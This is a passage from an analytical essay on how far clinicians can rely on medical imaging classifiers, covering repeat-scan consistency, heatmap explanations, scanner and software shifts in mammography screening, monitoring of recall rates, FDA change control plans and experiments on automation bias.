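Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 20 points between patients and 5 points between repeat scans of one patient. The intraclass correlation (ICC) is 400 / 425, or 0.94, which is high, but a patient whose average score is 48 would still score above an operating threshold of 50 on about a third of her scans. A hospital should therefore also count how many classifications change between repeat scans. A high ICC doesn't rule out a shortcut either. A classifier that relies on a chest drain would give similar scores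 to two X-rays taken an hour apart, because the drain appears in both.

In ultrasound, a classifier's result can depend on who holds the probe. In *Human-AI collaboration for ultrasound diagnosis of thyroid nodules*, Edström, Makouei and colleagues (2025) had 20 doctors and medical students in Copenhagen scan the same five patients, one with thyroid cancer and four with benign nodules. Each participant chose a still image and ran S-Detect, a classifier built into the Samsung machines, which classified the nodule as possibly benign or possibly malignant. Its accuracy averaged 71.3% and ranged from 40% to 100% across participants.

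With only five patients, that range means between two and five correct calls. S-Detect was right on every scan of one cyst and one benign tumour, on 90% of the scans of one benign goitre and 55% of another, and on only 15% of the scans of the one cancer. If all 20 participants had these same chances of a correct call, we would expect one or two of them to get all five right and about one to get only two right. The range therefore doesn't show that some operators consistently obtain better outputs than others, and accuracy did not differ significantly between students and experienced doctors. The experiment does show that S-Detect can make opposite calls on two images of the same nodule.

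For the goitre with 55% correct calls, scans by two different people would agree only about half the time, so a clinician could learn almost nothing from a single call. The calls on the cancer were more consistent, but most were wrong, so consistency doesn't guarantee accuracy. Five patients are too few to estimate S-Detect's general accuracy, as Li and Wang (2026) also caution in *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis*. But Edström and colleagues cite studies in which the breast version of S-Detect also gave conflicting diagnoses from two views of the same lesion in 11.6–18.1% of cases. A clinician can guard against this by running the classifier on several images and giving the output little weight if the calls conflict.

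Changing the equipment can also change the output. Li and Wang describe a classifier for detecting thyroid cancer in cells on glass slides. On the same 100 slides, its AUC was 0.978 with images from a slide scanner and 0.895 with images from a smartphone, so differences between patients can't explain the gap. Training the classifier on images with varied colours raised the smartphone figure to 0.960, so colour was probably responsible for much of the loss. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* (Borra, Dey and colleagues, 2026) reports an average AUC loss of 0.05 for prostate MRI models trained on one manufacturer's scans or one scanning protocol and tested on another. The patients may have differed too in that comparison, so the change in equipment or protocol may not explain the whole loss.

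Retraining matters because training involves chance. The random seed sets the model's starting weights and the order of the images, among other things, so two runs on the same data produce different models. Duede worries that such models may score equally well on a test but behave differently in use, a problem computer scientists call underspecification. Alexander D'Amour and colleagues at Google demonstrated this in 2020 with classifiers for diabetic eye disease that differed only in their seeds. The classifiers did about equally well on the standard test, but their accuracy varied more on photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data.

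Two versions of a classifier can be equally accurate but disagree about many images. If each finds the cancer in 90 of 100 women who have it, they may miss the same 10 women or entirely different ones, so an update from one version to the other could change the result for up to 20 of these women without changing sensitivity. Such disagreement matters even to a clinician who uses only one version. If versions that passed the same test disagree about unusual images, the test can't have shown which is right about them, and she has no reason to think it is hers. Agreement between versions is less informative, since versions trained on the same hospitals' images can all rely on the same shortcut.

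### What a heatmap shows

Heatmaps seem to offer a more direct check. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, explain how a widely used method, Grad-CAM, works. One of the networks they tested reduces each X-ray to a grid of 10 by 10 cells before it computes a score. For each cell, 1,024 channels record how strongly different learned patterns are present. Grad-CAM calculates how much the score would rise if the values in channel *k* increased slightly, and uses this as the channel's weight, *w*ₖ. If *A*ₖ is the channel's value in a cell, then

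heat in the cell = Σ *w*ₖ × *A*ₖ, or zero if the sum is negative

Software then enlarges the grid to the size of the X-ray and colours it.

The map shows where in the image the evidence for the output was, but not which of the 1,024 patterns supplied it. A drain can lie across the same part of the chest as a collapsed lung, so a classifier could produce much the same map whichever of the two it responded to. A map also wouldn't expose a cue spread over most of the image, like the ones that identified the hospital in the pneumonia study. In this type of network, the sums for all the cells, before the negative ones are set to zero, add up to a fixed multiple of the score, apart from a constant. The map therefore shows how the score is distributed across the image, and isn't independent evidence that the score is right.

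Some heatmaps hardly depend on what the classifier has learned. In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced a network's trained weights with random ones and found that the maps from some methods barely changed. Such a map may do little more than trace edges in the image. Grad-CAM passed this check, both in the 2018 study and when Chapagai and colleagues repeated it on their own networks. Chapagai and colleagues also cite studies in which several methods failed tests of robustness and repeatability. If a slight change to an image moves the highlighted region but leaves the output unchanged, a clinician can't safely treat either map as showing the reason for the output.

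Even a method that passes may be little help in spotting errors. Chapagai and colleagues trained two networks on NIH X-rays and tested them at the NIH, at Stanford and at two hospitals in Hanoi. For 520 findings that radiologists had outlined on the Stanford images, the hottest point of the Grad-CAM map fell inside the outline 57.5% of the time for one network and 38.1% for the other. Other radiologists who marked the same findings with a point placed it inside the outline 88.8% of the time.

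The researchers also measured how strongly each map concentrated on the chest, to see whether this distinguished correct positive calls from false alarms. For the more accurate network, a randomly chosen correct call had a more concentrated map than a randomly chosen false alarm 48% of the time at the NIH, which is about chance, and 62% of the time in Hanoi. The network's confidence was a better guide to which calls were correct. In Hanoi, 56.6% of its positive calls were false alarms. Keeping only the more confident half lowered this to 42.1%, while keeping only the half with the most concentrated maps lowered it to 50.3%.

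This measure is crude, because a false alarm for pneumonia usually also arises from something in the chest. Heat on the lung is therefore only a weak reason to believe an output. No radiologists read the maps in the study, so it doesn't show whether they could have used finer details or how the maps would have affected their decisions. Maps can still help researchers find possible shortcuts, and heat on a left or right marker is a good reason to doubt an output. In the COVID-19 images, the maps highlighted these markers, and swapping them confirmed the effect.

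### Being right by luck

Suppose a patient with a collapsed lung already has a chest drain, and a classifier that responds to drains labels her X-ray positive. A clinician who accepts the result is right, but partly by luck. A drain often stays in for a while after the lung has re-expanded, and the classifier would also have labeled an X-ray taken during that time as positive.

Philosophers such as Ernest Sosa and Duncan Pritchard call the missing property safety. A belief is safe if it would still be true in similar cases where the person formed it in the same way. Someone who reads the correct time from a stopped clock has a true belief that isn't safe, because she would have been wrong if she had looked a few minutes later. Philosophers usually propose safety as a condition for knowledge, not for justification, so a clinician who has read a sound validation study may still be reasonable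 in believing the classifier's result.

Learning about the shortcut gives her an undercutting defeater, but its strength depends on the image. If the patient has no drain, a "normal" call loses much of its value as evidence, because the classifier's main cue would be missing whether or not the lung had collapsed. A positive call on the same patient keeps more of its value, since a drain can't have produced it.

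For screening, safety needs the same adjustment as reliability did. The belief that a flagged woman has cancer can't be safe, but the belief that her risk is about 13% can be, if about the same share of flagged women would have cancer with a different technician, exposure or machine. Stability tests examine these variations, so their results are evidence about safety. They don't determine how similar a case must be to count, which is the generality problem again.

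### Signs that nobody recognises

A clinician who trusts only outputs based on features that radiologists recognise could miss real signs of disease. The philosopher Cameron Buckner discussed this possibility in 2020, drawing on research into adversarial examples, which are images with changes too small for people to notice that still alter a network's output. Some of this research suggests that the changes exploit patterns that mean nothing to people but do predict the right answer on new images. Buckner asks whether such features are worth scientific study or are artefacts of how networks process images. A texture too fine for a radiologist to see might be an early effect of a tumour, in which case ignoring it would mean losing good evidence.

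A strong signal that people can't see may have nothing to do with the disease. For example, neural networks can predict patients' race from X-rays. Adversarial examples are another reason for caution, because they show that a classifier's output can change when nothing about the patient has.

Whether a feature keeps predicting the disease under varied conditions is therefore a better test than whether clinicians can recognise it. A hospital's stamp is easy to recognise but worthless for diagnosis, whereas an unnamed texture that kept predicting biopsy results across many hospitals, scanners and retrained models would deserve considerable weight. But the tests have to vary the right things. Hospitals everywhere treat collapsed lungs with drains, so a classifier that relied on drains could do well at every site and still miss collapsed lungs in untreated patients. Zech and colleagues warn that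 models of this kind may generalise well but have little clinical use. Someone who recognises the drain will know to test the classifier on patients who haven't been treated yet. When nobody can name the feature, developers have to try many more variations and can be less sure that they have tried the ones that matter.

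## Does the justification survive a new hospital, a new scanner or the passing of time?

Even a classifier that responds to real signs of disease can start making errors when a hospital replaces its scanners, because it may score the new images differently. A distribution shift is a difference between the images or patients a classifier was tested on and those it is now used on. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* documented such a shift as it happened, in a study that tested Google's mammography classifier on archived NHS images and then ran it silently in working clinics.

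### A good test followed by too many alarms

The archived images came from 115,973 women at five British screening services, most of them screened in 2015 or 2016. Counting every cancer diagnosed within 39 months, the classifier had a sensitivity of 54.1%, compared with 43.7% for the first human reader. Its specificity was 94.3% against the reader's 95.2%, well within the five-point margin set in advance. It flagged a quarter of the women who later had interval cancers. At women's first screens, where a reader has no earlier images for comparison, it would have recalled 7.1% of the women, compared with 11.8% for the first reader. The results were similar at all five services, although the services read mammograms and settled disagreements in different ways. Moving a classifier to another hospital therefore need not reduce its accuracy, at least when someone chooses a threshold for each hospital,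 as the researchers did here.

The classifier flagged 6.3% of women imaged on an older Hologic machine, the Lorad Selenia, but 10.9% of those imaged on its successor, the Selenia Dimensions. Only 4,692 women were imaged on the newer machine, but the gap is far too large to be due to chance. Comparing manufacturers would not have revealed the gap, because the classifier performed about equally well on Hologic, GE and Siemens images overall.

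The silent run took place at 12 sites of two London services between November 2023 and February 2024. The researchers had set the thresholds using images from 2016. After about two weeks, they checked how many women the classifier was flagging and reset both thresholds.

| Share of women recalled | Service 1 | Service 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier, original threshold | 11.3% | 12.3% |
| Human first reader, same weeks | 3.8% | 5.3% |
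| Classifier, reset threshold | 6.7% | 10.0% |
| Human first reader, same weeks | 4.7% | 4.7% |

They wanted the classifier to recall at most two percentage points more women than the first reader. The reset narrowly met this target at one service but left a gap of more than five points at the other. No patient was affected, because the human readers never saw the output. If the classifier had been the second reader, most of the extra alarms would have gone to arbitration.

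The researchers blame new machines, a changed mix of cases, and human readers who had become less likely to recall patients. The change in the readers alone would widen the gap between them and the classifier, even if the classifier's behavior stayed the same. The study can't show how much each cause contributed.

### Why the ranking can hold while the calls go wrong

The classifier's AUC for single breasts was 0.98 both on the archived images and in the silent run. This is consistent with the table because the AUC depends only on the order of the scores. If a new machine raises every score by the same amount, women with cancer still score higher than healthy women as often as before, but more women in both groups exceed the unchanged threshold.

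Suppose scores average 30 for healthy women and 59 for women with cancer, and are normally distributed in each group with a standard deviation of 10. The threshold is 46, and 80 of 10,000 women have cancer.

| | Scores as tested | All scores 4 points higher | All scores 4 points lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers flagged, of 80 | 72 | 76 | 65 |
| Healthy women flagged, of 9,920 | 544 | 1,142 | 226 |
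| Positive calls that are right | 12% | 6% | 22% |
| AUC | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

A rise of four points doubles the false alarms, which is roughly what the London services saw. A fall of four points is more dangerous because it looks like an improvement. Radiologists get fewer alarms and a larger share of them are correct, but the classifier misses 15 cancers instead of 8.

Moving the threshold by four points would undo either change, but it can't help if the new images also make cancers harder to tell from healthy tissue. Both problems seem to have occurred in the Swiss study by Blum and colleagues. At a single threshold, the classifier flagged 23.5% of women on Siemens machines and 5.0% on Philips machines. The best thresholds were 37 for Siemens, 30 for GE and 16 for Philips, and using them cut the share of women flagged overall from 18.6% to 12.7%. Even with its own threshold for Philips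 images, the classifier missed eight of the 33 cancers that radiologists had found on them. Blum and colleagues conclude that a programme may have to stop using a classifier on some machines. The vendor had licensed this classifier for all three manufacturers' machines, and neither the programme nor its radiologists knew at first that the scores differed.

The AUC of 0.98 in London is also weaker evidence than it looks. The silent run included only 73 cancers, all found by human readers at that screening, so any cancer they missed counted as healthy. The archived AUC of 0.98 used the same short follow-up, so the comparison is fair, but it shows only that the classifier still gave high rankings to the cancers that readers found.

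### What can change

Shifts differ in their causes and in how they affect a classifier's calls. In *Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography*, Schurz, Solander and colleagues (2025) used Swedish screening images to measure the effects of several shifts. They set thresholds for three classifiers on deliberately unrepresentative samples, then applied them to a representative one.

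A new hospital's patients may differ from those used to set the classifier's thresholds. Thresholds set on a sample that left out women with the densest breasts produced 27% to 35% more false positives in the full population. There were so few of these women that leaving them out had no significant effect on the AUC, so a report giving only the AUC would not have shown the problem.

Changing the equipment harmed performance more. Thresholds set on GE images and applied to Philips images raised the false positive rate by 63% to 442%, depending on the classifier. Thresholds set on Philips images and applied to GE images cut the number of cancers detected by 13% to 33%. The women at the different sites were similar in age and breast density, so the difference in machines probably caused these changes. All three classifiers did better on Philips images than on GE images, whereas the Swiss classifier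 did worst on Philips. A radiologist therefore can't infer from such studies that one make of machine is good or bad for classifiers in general, so someone has to test her classifier on her machine.

If the disease becomes rarer or more common, the predictive values change even when sensitivity and specificity don't, just as the predictive values differed between younger and older women.

Labels can also shift when people change what counts as a case of the disease. In the Swedish data, the same radiologists' readings had a sensitivity of 93% when only cancers diagnosed within one year counted, and 54% when those diagnosed within three years counted. Using mismatched labels to set a threshold or retrain the model leads to mistakes about patients.

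Time matters mostly because imaging machines and their software change. When Schurz and colleagues set thresholds using healthy women from early years and women with cancer from later years, false positives rose by 87% to 130%. They attribute the rise mainly to new machine models and software versions.

Such changes are frequent. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* (Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues, 2026) collected the settings of 498 British mammography machines. There were seven models, each running between two and seven software versions. Siemens machines used anything from 80% to 150% of the standard X-ray dose, and one centre used image processing that no other centre did. The audit read settings from images of a plastic test object and ran no classifier, so it measures opportunities for a shift rather than actual shifts.

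Ciurescu and colleagues report that in one British regional programme, the classifier would have recalled 48.3% of women at the vendor's threshold, and that local calibration reduced this to 13.0%. The programme needed a separate threshold for each version of the imaging machines' software, because an upgrade had roughly tripled the classifier's recall rate. According to Mackenzie and colleagues, that upgrade changed the sharpness of the images in a way that people could hardly see.

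### What a hospital can check, and how soon

A hospital can test a classifier on its own stored images before using it, which would have caught the 48.3%. But to confirm that a woman was healthy, the hospital needs her next screening result, which in Britain comes three years later. The images with the most trustworthy outcomes are therefore the oldest, and may come from machines that the hospital has since replaced. The London thresholds failed for this reason. A sensible compromise is to use older images to check that the classifier ranks cancers above healthy cases, and recent images to set the threshold. The hospital can choose a threshold that flags a manageable share of women without knowing their outcomes.

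After that the hospital has to monitor the classifier, and some faults show up much sooner than others. Suppose it expects a sensitivity of 90% and wants to notice a fall to 80%. For an 80% chance of noticing, using the usual 5% significance level, the number of cancers it needs is

*n* = (1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1) + 0.84 × √(0.8 × 0.2))² / (0.9 − 0.8)² ≈ 85

At 8 cancers per 1,000 women, that means screening about 10,700 women. The two London services together screened about that many in ten weeks. But they would then have to wait for the missed cancers to appear, which can take until the next screening round, and the machines may have changed again by then.

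A tighter estimate takes longer still. The NHS researchers calculate that comparing the classifier with human readers to within five points requires 150 to 200 screen-detected cancers in each subgroup, which they equate with 10,000 to 15,000 examinations. That seems too few, because screening found fewer than 8 cancers per 1,000 women in their own archived data. Finding 150 to 200 cancers would therefore take at least 19,000 to 25,000 examinations.

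By contrast, a service can measure the recall rate without knowing any outcomes. By the same method, it would need to screen only about 260 women to detect a rise from 6.3% to 10.9%, which is less than a week's work for either London service. Smaller changes take longer to detect. If a service screens 400 women a week and the classifier flags 6.5% of them on average, the weekly figure will vary between about 4% and 9% by chance, so the service should look at several weeks together.

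Speed has a price, because the recall rate reveals almost nothing about missed cancers:

share flagged = frequency of cancer × sensitivity + (1 − frequency of cancer) × (1 − specificity)

If 8 in every 1,000 women screened have cancer, a classifier with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity flags 5.7% of women. If its sensitivity falls to 80% and nothing else changes, it flags 5.6%. Detecting that difference would require data from around 650,000 women. A stable percentage of women flagged is good evidence that healthy women's scores haven't changed, but a new machine could blur the tiny calcium deposits that reveal some cancers without noticeably changing that percentage.

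If a classifier flags more women because more of them have cancer, raising the threshold to bring the recall rate back down will make it miss some of those cancers. A rise in cancer can't be the main reason it flagged more women in the London case, since even doubling the frequency of cancer would add less than one percentage point to the share flagged.

The more a programme defers to a classifier, the harder it is to monitor the classifier's mistakes. If two people also read every mammogram, they will find many of the cancers that the classifier misses, and the service can count them within weeks. Those cancers stay hidden for much longer if nobody looks at the images that the classifier calls normal. Radiologists could read a random sample of these images. In the invented example with a threshold of 46, though, only 8 of the 9,384 negative calls were wrong before the scores shifted, so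 a sample of 1,000 would contain about one missed cancer, which the radiologist might also miss.

### A known change is a reason for doubt

A classifier's track record is evidence about its next call only if the next image resembles those in the record. A radiologist who learns that her hospital has replaced its scanners therefore has an undercutting defeater, because the figures that supported the classifier's calls came from conditions that no longer hold.

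A change in conditions defeats the justification only if there is evidence that changes of that kind affect classifiers. Conditions always change a little, so if every change counted, nobody could rely on a classifier for longer than a day. There is plenty of evidence that new machine models, upgrades to the machines' software and altered image processing affect classifiers, and none that changes in administrative staff do. Mackenzie and colleagues add that manufacturers' notes on an upgrade are not always complete, so a hospital can't safely dismiss an upgrade because its notes don't mention images.

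The radiologist knows that the machine has changed and that similar changes have doubled or tripled recall rates elsewhere, so she would be ignoring evidence if she carried on as before. This is true even if the classifier happens to be just as accurate on the new machine, although an externalist might object that her beliefs would then still come from a reliable process, as indeed they would.

A check can restore the justification, but only for the kinds of error it can detect. Two weeks of normal recall rates remove most of the worry that the threshold now flags too many women or too few. They do little to show whether the classifier now misses some type of cancer, so a cautious service might keep a second human reader for images from the new machine until it has recorded enough cancers to check.

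Until then, the doubt can affect positive and negative calls differently. If the classifier has begun to flag twice as many women because all its scores have risen, a "suspicious" call is about half as likely to be right as it was, while a "normal" call is slightly more likely to be right. If it has begun to flag far fewer, a radiologist should worry about the "normal" calls. The doubt is not automatically a reason to prefer her own reading, since image processing also affects which cancers people detect.

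All this assumes that she knows about the upgrade. The regional programme's upgrade is a real counterpart to the overnight software update imagined earlier, and she could hardly have noticed the change in sharpness herself. Only the people who keep the records can connect a jump in the recall rate with the date of an upgrade.

### Is an updated classifier the same source?

Vendors also change the classifier itself. In the United States, a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness normally needs a new submission to the FDA. If the FDA has already authorised a predetermined change control plan, the vendor can make the changes in that plan without applying again. According to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the plan describes the intended changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and their likely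 effects.

In the first final version of this guidance, issued in December 2024, the FDA includes among suitable changes retraining on new data and accepting images from additional makes, models or versions of a scanner. The vendor should set the criteria for success beforehand and keep the test images separate from those used in training. It should compare each new version with both the previous one and the original, so that small losses don't add up unnoticed. If a version fails and the vendor can't trace the failure to something outside the plan, it should not release that version. Users should learn what has changed and how the current version performs. These are recommendations, and the FDA may accept other approaches.

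A classifier's record does not automatically apply to a retrained version. Ciurescu and colleagues argue that an evaluation of Transpara 1.7.0 does not support a claim about Transpara in general. They also object that several of the studies they reviewed don't specify the version tested. Equally accurate versions can miss different cancers, so the old version's record doesn't show that the new one is right about the same patients.

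A classifier's performance can change even when nobody has altered it, so strictness about versions can also mislead. The Google classifier in London ran the same fixed calculation on images from 2016 and 2023, but its recall rate went wrong on the later images. For a reliabilist, the process that produces a radiologist's belief includes the imaging machine, its settings and the threshold as well as the model. Changing any of these can produce a different process, though changing the model doesn't necessarily make the process less reliable. After a change, it is more useful to ask which parts of the old evidence still apply.

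An update to the classifier is easier to check than an update to the scanner. A hospital can run the new version on thousands of stored mammograms whose outcomes it already knows, and compare its results with the old version's within days. If 200 of those women had cancer, the hospital can see which cancers only the new version detects and which only the old one detects. It can't test a new scanner this way, because the earlier patients were never imaged on it. The stored images are an imperfect test even for the classifier, because they come from past machines, and a vendor that tests version after version on them may end up fitting its model to them.

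Change control plans deal mainly with what the classifier's vendor does. The vendor may have planned for a scanner manufacturer's software upgrade, but someone still has to notice when it arrives. The FDA asks vendors whether they can return a classifier to its previous version if an update fails, but Mackenzie and colleagues warn that some changes to mammography machines can't be reversed. The hospital would then have to find a new threshold, wait for a retrained model or stop using the classifier on that machine.

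## How is over-reliance measured, and how common is it?

Even when a hospital tests its classifier carefully, a radiologist can give its outputs too much weight (automation bias) or too little (automation neglect). Researchers can't tell which from a single decision, because if she and the classifier both label a mammogram normal, she may have copied its output or reached the same view herself. To tell these apart, they need to record her first reading, the classifier's output and her final reading for each case.

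### Three records for each case

As an invented example, suppose a radiologist reads 1,000 images for a finding that is either present or absent, then sees the classifier's output and may change her mind.

| Her first reading | Classifier's output | Cases | Final reading wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 800 | 0 |
| Right | Wrong | 70 | 14 |
| Wrong | Right | 100 | 40 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 30 | 30 |

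The clinician changed her reading only when the classifier contradicted it. In 70 cases she was right and the classifier was wrong, and she switched to the wrong answer in 14 of these (20%). In another 100 cases she was wrong and the classifier was right. She accepted the correction in 60 of these and rejected it in 40 (40%). Researchers usually treat frequent switching from right to wrong as a sign of automation bias, and frequent rejection of correct outputs as a sign of automation neglect. The last row counts towards neither rate, although the classifier's agreement may have made her more confident in a wrong answer.

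The 14 errors are 20% of the cases in which she could have made such a switch, but only 1.4% of all cases and 17% of her 84 final errors. A published rate is therefore hard to interpret without its denominator. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) reports a rate of about 7% among 28 pathology experts and cites an earlier review that found rates of 6% to 11% in other medical fields.

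Over-reliance can lead to errors of commission or omission. A radiologist makes an error of commission if she acts on a false output, for example by recalling a healthy woman because the classifier marked a harmless cyst. She makes an error of omission if she misses a cancer because the classifier didn't mark it. Omissions are harder to identify, because a radiologist who misses a cancer after a "normal" output might also have missed it without the classifier.

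When the answer is a number, researchers can measure how far the reader moved towards the output:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (output − first estimate)

Rosbach and colleagues had experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with a classifier's estimate. An expert who first says 40%, sees a classifier's estimate of 60% and settles on 50% has given that estimate a weight of 0.5. A weight of 0 means the expert ignored the classifier's estimate, and a weight of 1 means the expert adopted it.

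The experts' final estimates depended almost as much on the output as on their own first estimates. Rosbach and colleagues take this as confirming an anchoring bias, meaning that a piece of information pulls a judgment towards it more than it should. But half is the right weight for an output that is as accurate as the expert and makes independent errors. If her errors have a standard deviation of *s* and the classifier's have one of *c*, and they are independent, the weight that gives the smallest expected squared error is

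*s*² / (*s*² + *c*²)

If the standard deviation of the errors is 15 points for an expert and 10 for the classifier, the best weight for the classifier's output is 0.69, so an expert who gave it a weight of 0.5 would be relying on it too little. If the two sets of errors have a correlation of 0.5, the best weight rises to 0.86, because the expert's own estimate then adds less information.

Many experiments don't record a clinician's diagnosis before showing the AI's. This can make over-reliance look more common than it is, because clinicians can make the same mistake as the AI on a difficult case without seeing its answer. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, which studied consultations and not images, doctors who saw a wrong AI diagnosis gave the same wrong diagnosis in 29 of 51 consultations (57%). Doctors who never saw the AI's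 wrong diagnosis also gave it in 19 of 47 (40%), and the difference was not statistically significant.

Comparing a reader's answer with their first reading from weeks earlier only partly solves the problem. Readers who see the same image twice without any classifier sometimes change their answers, so some changes that look like deference to the classifier are ordinary inconsistency.

### What happens when the output is wrong

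The best-known experiment on mammography, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), has no unaided readings. In it, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each with a category suggested by a supposed AI system. They used BI-RADS, a standard scale on which 1 is normal and 5 is highly suggestive of cancer. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The last column of the table averages the reported accuracies with correct and with wrong suggestions, weighted 28 to 12.

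| Radiologists | Accuracy, correct suggestion | Accuracy, wrong suggestion | Over the 40 mammograms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | about 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | about 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | about 71% |

The suggestions clearly had a strong effect, and long experience only partly protected radiologists. But the 60-point gap for inexperienced readers combines the benefit of correct suggestions with the harm of wrong ones. If these readers would have rated half the mammograms correctly without AI, benefit and harm each account for about 30 points. If they would have rated 75% correctly, harm accounts for nearly all of the gap.

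*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, 2026) has the same limitation. In this experiment, 20 radiology residents read reports of 15 invented breast cases, each with a percentage risk of cancer attributed to AI. Residents early in their training chose the correct management in 45.3% of cases when the stated risk was badly wrong, compared with 77.3% when the risk was accurate. Residents who had completed a breast imaging rotation chose correctly about as often in both cases (89.3% and 90.7%). The residents saw no images, so the experiment measured how they weighed a stated risk against a written description.

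People may follow wrong advice as readily when they think it comes from a colleague as when they think it comes from AI. In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) showed eight chest X-rays, with diagnostic advice, to 138 radiologists and 127 doctors in internal or emergency medicine. Human experts had written all the advice, but half the participants were told it came from an AI system. Wrong advice greatly reduced accuracy, and its stated source made no significant difference. The radiologists rated the advice lower when they thought it came from AI, but this did not stop them from following it.

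Gaube and colleagues gave each doctor two cases with wrong advice and called a doctor "susceptible" if she misdiagnosed both. Of the radiologists, 28% were susceptible and another 28% got both cases right. If every radiologist had a 50% chance of error on each case, about a quarter would get both wrong and a quarter would get both right. The observed shares are only slightly larger, so the experiment gives little evidence that some radiologists are consistently more gullible than others.

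In double reading, a first opinion can even be easier to reject when it comes from AI than when it comes from a person. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* compared second readers who saw a first opinion from one or the other. When the first opinion was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if it came from AI. Reliance also depends on effort. In a randomised experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2,784 people labelled data, and they were less likely to correct an AI suggestion if doing so took extra work.

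### Experiments with an unaided baseline

In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) had ten readers from the British screening programme read 60 mammograms alone and then, six weeks later, with a commercial classifier. The readers had a median of 14 years' experience. The set included 14 cancers the classifier had missed. The median reader found 71% of these cancers alone but only 39% with the classifier. These errors of omission by experienced readers are much harder to attribute to difficult images, because the readers did better on the same images alone. Eye-tracking also showed that readers fixated on these images slightly less often with the classifier, 0.44 times a second instead of 0.47.

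On another 14 mammograms, the classifier marked a suspicious area in a healthy breast. The readers' median specificity on these mammograms rose from 21% without the classifier to 39% with it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows one normal mammogram on which six of the ten readers marked a suspicious area when reading alone. Only two did so with the classifier, even though it displayed three false prompts. The prompts' low suspicion scores, 10 and 35 out of 100, may have reassured the readers.

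Both results would also follow if the readers had become less willing to recall anyone by the second session. The unaided session always came first, so the design can't rule this out. But Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, reports that eye movements changed only on images where the classifier was wrong, which a general reluctance to recall wouldn't explain. In another eye-tracking study, though, the classifier improved detection and helped radiologists give more of their attention to suspicious areas, according to RSNA's *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms*.

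A French experiment measured how a classifier both helped and harmed diagnosis on the same slides. In *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* (Bellahsen-Harrar, Lubrano and colleagues, 2025), eight pathologists diagnosed 115 biopsies of the larynx with and without the classifier, in random order. Their sensitivity for invasive cancer was 82.7% without it and 88.8% with it. Over the 312 readings of slides with cancer, that means about 54 misses without the classifier and 35 with it.

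The classifier was also wrong in 19 of the 35 misses, and in five of those the pathologist had found the cancer when reading alone. In these five cases, the pathologist probably switched from a right answer to a wrong one. Overall, pathologists found a net 19 more cancers with the classifier, but the five misses are still troubling because they were partly avoidable. The classifier had given a low confidence score to every cancer where its errors misled the pathologists, and the less experienced pathologists did not take this into account.

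These experiments don't measure how often over-reliance occurs in a clinic, because they included far more wrong outputs than a clinician would see there. The suggestions were wrong for 12 of the 40 mammograms in the study by Dratsch and colleagues, and the classifier was wrong on 28 of the 60 in the study by Taib and colleagues. In the earlier example of 10,000 women, a classifier with a sensitivity of 90% misses eight of 80 cancers. If the readers' sensitivity for those eight fell by 32 points because the classifier didn't flag them, as in the British experiment, they would miss two or three more cancers. To make up for that, the classifier would have to raise their sensitivity for the other 72 by about four points.

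This calculation is rough because readers may behave differently in a clinic. *Augmentation or erosion* concludes that the evidence of harm comes from single studies or weak designs and doesn't establish how large or lasting the effect is. The evidence also covers few kinds of imaging. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* notes that nobody has yet exposed sonographers to deliberately wrong suggestions during a live scan.

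### Do explanations protect readers?

An explanation might help a reader notice that a classifier's output rests on something irrelevant. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a 2026 experiment, led by Filippo Pesapane, in which heatmaps seemed to offer this protection. Six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms unaided, then with a classifier's suggested category, and then with both the category and a heatmap, with at least a month between sessions. The researchers had secretly shifted 30% of the suggestions by one category.

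When readers saw the AI's suggestion before deciding, they followed shifted suggestions in 65 of 180 readings (36%) without heatmaps and in 32 of 180 (18%) with them. The rate fell most among the least experienced radiologists, from 41.7% to 20.0%. Some of these readings would have been wrong anyway, since readers without AI help were 86.2% accurate on the unshifted cases.

The halving may overstate the heatmaps' effect. Radiologists always saw the heatmaps last, after reading the same images twice. The researchers' adjusted odds ratio of 0.56 (95% confidence interval 0.44 to 0.71) is also weaker than the 0.38 calculated from the raw counts. In addition, the researchers altered the suggested category but not the classifier. If the heatmaps came from the unaltered classifier, they could have conflicted with the false category and revealed the error. When a classifier makes a real mistake,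 its heatmap would be consistent with that mistake.

A much larger experiment tested explanations from a biased model. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) recruited 457 American hospital clinicians, including nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays and judged how likely each of three causes was: pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease. Each clinician first assessed two patients without AI.

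| Condition | Change from the unaided accuracy of 73.0% |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points |
| Standard model with explanations | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with explanations | −9.1 points |

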